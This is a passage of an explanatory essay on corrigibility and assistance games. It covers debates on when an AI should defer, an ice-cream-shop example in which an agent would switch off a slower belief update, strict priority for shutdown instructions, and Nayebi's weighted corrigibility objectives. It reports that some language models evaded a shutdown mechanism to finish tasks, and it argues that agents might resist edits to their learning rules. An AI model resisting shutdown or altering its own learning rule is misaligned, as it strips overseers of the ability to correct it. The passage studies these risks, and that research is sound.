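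Russell and Yudkowsky debated the problem on Astral Codex Ten. Russell replied that an agent with more to learn acts cautiously and asks permission, including permission to stay on and observe people unless it is certain that doing so is harmless. He argued that the paperclip story requires a prior that gives zero probability to what people want. He thought that even if the prior omitted the true utility function but included one that was 0.1% different, people would get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve alone.

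Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring before it is certain, once it expects further information to be worth less than the effort of getting it. He thinks that with any learning rule people now know how to write, the AI's average goal would be far from human values at that point. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the main disagreement is over whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people's values that nobody can correct.

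The evidence on misspecification suggests that it could, even with a less strange prior than the one in the paperclip story. The ice-cream agent in the shop with no chocolate could become certain of the wrong preference even though its prior allowed for the right one. A designer also can't count on the final error being as small as 0.1%, because Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the human model can, in the worst case, lead to a large final error.

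Rohin Shah, who has worked on assistance games, sees nothing wrong with a well-specified agent that eventually stops deferring. Good parents, for example, don't grant an angry toddler's wish that they were dead. Shah also expects a well-specified agent to learn for a very long time first. An agent with a billion years ahead of it could reasonably spend a thousand of them learning one more bit about what people want, if there were more than a one in a million chance that this would double the value of the outcome.

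But Shah agrees that nobody knows how to specify the human model and the space of rewards correctly, and that even a small mistake might be catastrophic. He adds that with deep learning, designers don't decide how the trained system reasons. They can train it to behave well on examples, but many programs would behave the same way on those examples, and only some would represent uncertainty about what people want.

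A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post argued that people's mistakes are mostly harmless if the agent knows exactly what kind of mistakes they make, so the real danger is that its model of people is wrong. In an assistance game, the commenter added, people can correct the agent's beliefs about their goals but not the rule it uses to form them. The commenter suspected that Bayesian reasoning itself might be the obstacle, and that giving an agent Bayesian uncertainty about values might be counterproductive in the long term.

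### Whether an agent would keep a slower update

Safe Bayes restrains an agent's learning by changing the rule by which it forms its beliefs. Arbital argues that an AI would by default resist people's attempts to edit its goal or how it learns that goal. By the same reasoning, an advanced agent might change the rule back.

Suppose an agent thinks a customer is equally likely to prefer vanilla or chocolate, and will see the customer make one purchase before it orders for them. Ordering the right flavour scores 1 and the wrong one 0. The agent can also ask the customer first, which subtracts 0.15 from its score, and it trusts the answer completely. With β = 2, ordinary updating would leave it 88% sure after the purchase, so it would order without asking. With a learning rate of 0.5 it would be only 73% sure, so it would ask. If the agent uses its own model to compare the two rules in advance,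 it expects to score 0.88 with ordinary updating and 0.85 with the slower kind, so it would switch the slower update off if given the choice.

After the purchase, the agent is 73% sure and prefers to ask, so it would no longer choose a faster update over the slower one. The incentive to avoid the slower update arises only for an agent that can plan its own future learning and alter its code, which a simple shopping assistant can't do.

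Slower updating is meant for errors that the agent's model leaves out, so the agent can't use that model to see why it should guard against them. It would accept slower updating if it understood the purpose. If its model included the possibility that the shop had no chocolate, for instance, it would see why five vanilla purchases might mean little, but it could then handle that possibility by ordinary updating. Safe Bayes does record which learning rates have worked best, and this might persuade an agent that could treat the record as evidence against its own model.

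### Ranking deference above the task

The alternative is to make the agent defer for reasons that don't depend on what it has learned about rewards. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction strict priority over the task, so that no amount of task reward can make up for disobeying it. The agent also prefers shutting down or staying on according to which the person tells it to do. This avoids the problem in Carey's game with a large reward for shutting down, where even a working agent shut down.

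A system can be told about a priority and still not act on it. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and others in which language models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes evaded a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence, than in the user's prompt.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) provides a mathematical basis for strict rankings in problems with a sequence of decisions. In its example, an agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route. But if safety always comes first, the smallest improvement in safety outweighs any reward. An assistant that ranked a customer's safety this way would never serve her ice cream if serving nothing were even slightly safer. Giving strict priority only to shutdown instructions is less restrictive, because people would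 rarely need to issue them.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses five separate objectives. In order of priority, they are waiting for a person's approval, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent adds up its scores on all five with decreasing weights, α₁ to α₅. For the first objective it scores +1 if it waits and −1 if it acts without approval or shuts itself down. One of the conditions on the weights is

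2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅,

where the task reward is always between −B and B. The left-hand side is what the agent loses by failing to wait. The right-hand side is the most it could gain on truthfulness, reversibility and the task together, so failing to wait never pays.

The agent defers however sure it is about the task. Even if it were certain that a customer loved vanilla and thought she often chose badly, it would still wait for her approval. Nayebi proved that in a single round, the best policy for such an agent also preserves the off switch and tells the truth. The result holds whatever the agent and the person each know, which matters because private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown, according to a finding by Garber and colleagues cited in *The Oversight Game* (2025).

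The theorem for many rounds limits the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, even if it has learned its objectives imperfectly. But its conditions are very restrictive, because they can all hold only if the agent values a reward one round later at less than an eleventh of the same reward now. If it values the later reward at a twelfth, the upper limit on the chance of failure grows about twelvefold with each extra round, so the theorem soon guarantees nothing unless the errors in the learned objectives are tiny.

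Developers would also have to measure deference, truthfulness and the rest accurately. If the agent misunderstood what counted as waiting, it could repeat the mistake of Carey's robot that treated two different actions as one. Nayebi acknowledges that a corrigible agent can still do harm. People are guaranteed to benefit only if shutting down is safe and someone shuts the agent down whenever their information suggests that its action would be worse than stopping.

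This agent asks before every action, however trivial, which brings back the problem of constant questions. *The Oversight Game* addresses this by studying when to use limited human oversight, without relying on the agent's uncertainty about preferences. A system could combine the two approaches by requiring approval for irreversible actions and using calibrated uncertainty to decide when to ask about the rest. It would then have to recognise which actions were irreversible.

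In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Max Harms proposed going further and making corrigibility the agent's only goal. He argues that a separate goal, such as curing cancer, gives an agent reasons to resist correction. His agent would instead follow people's instructions carefully, keep its side effects small and report anything that might be going wrong. It could work on curing cancer, but only if people asked it to.
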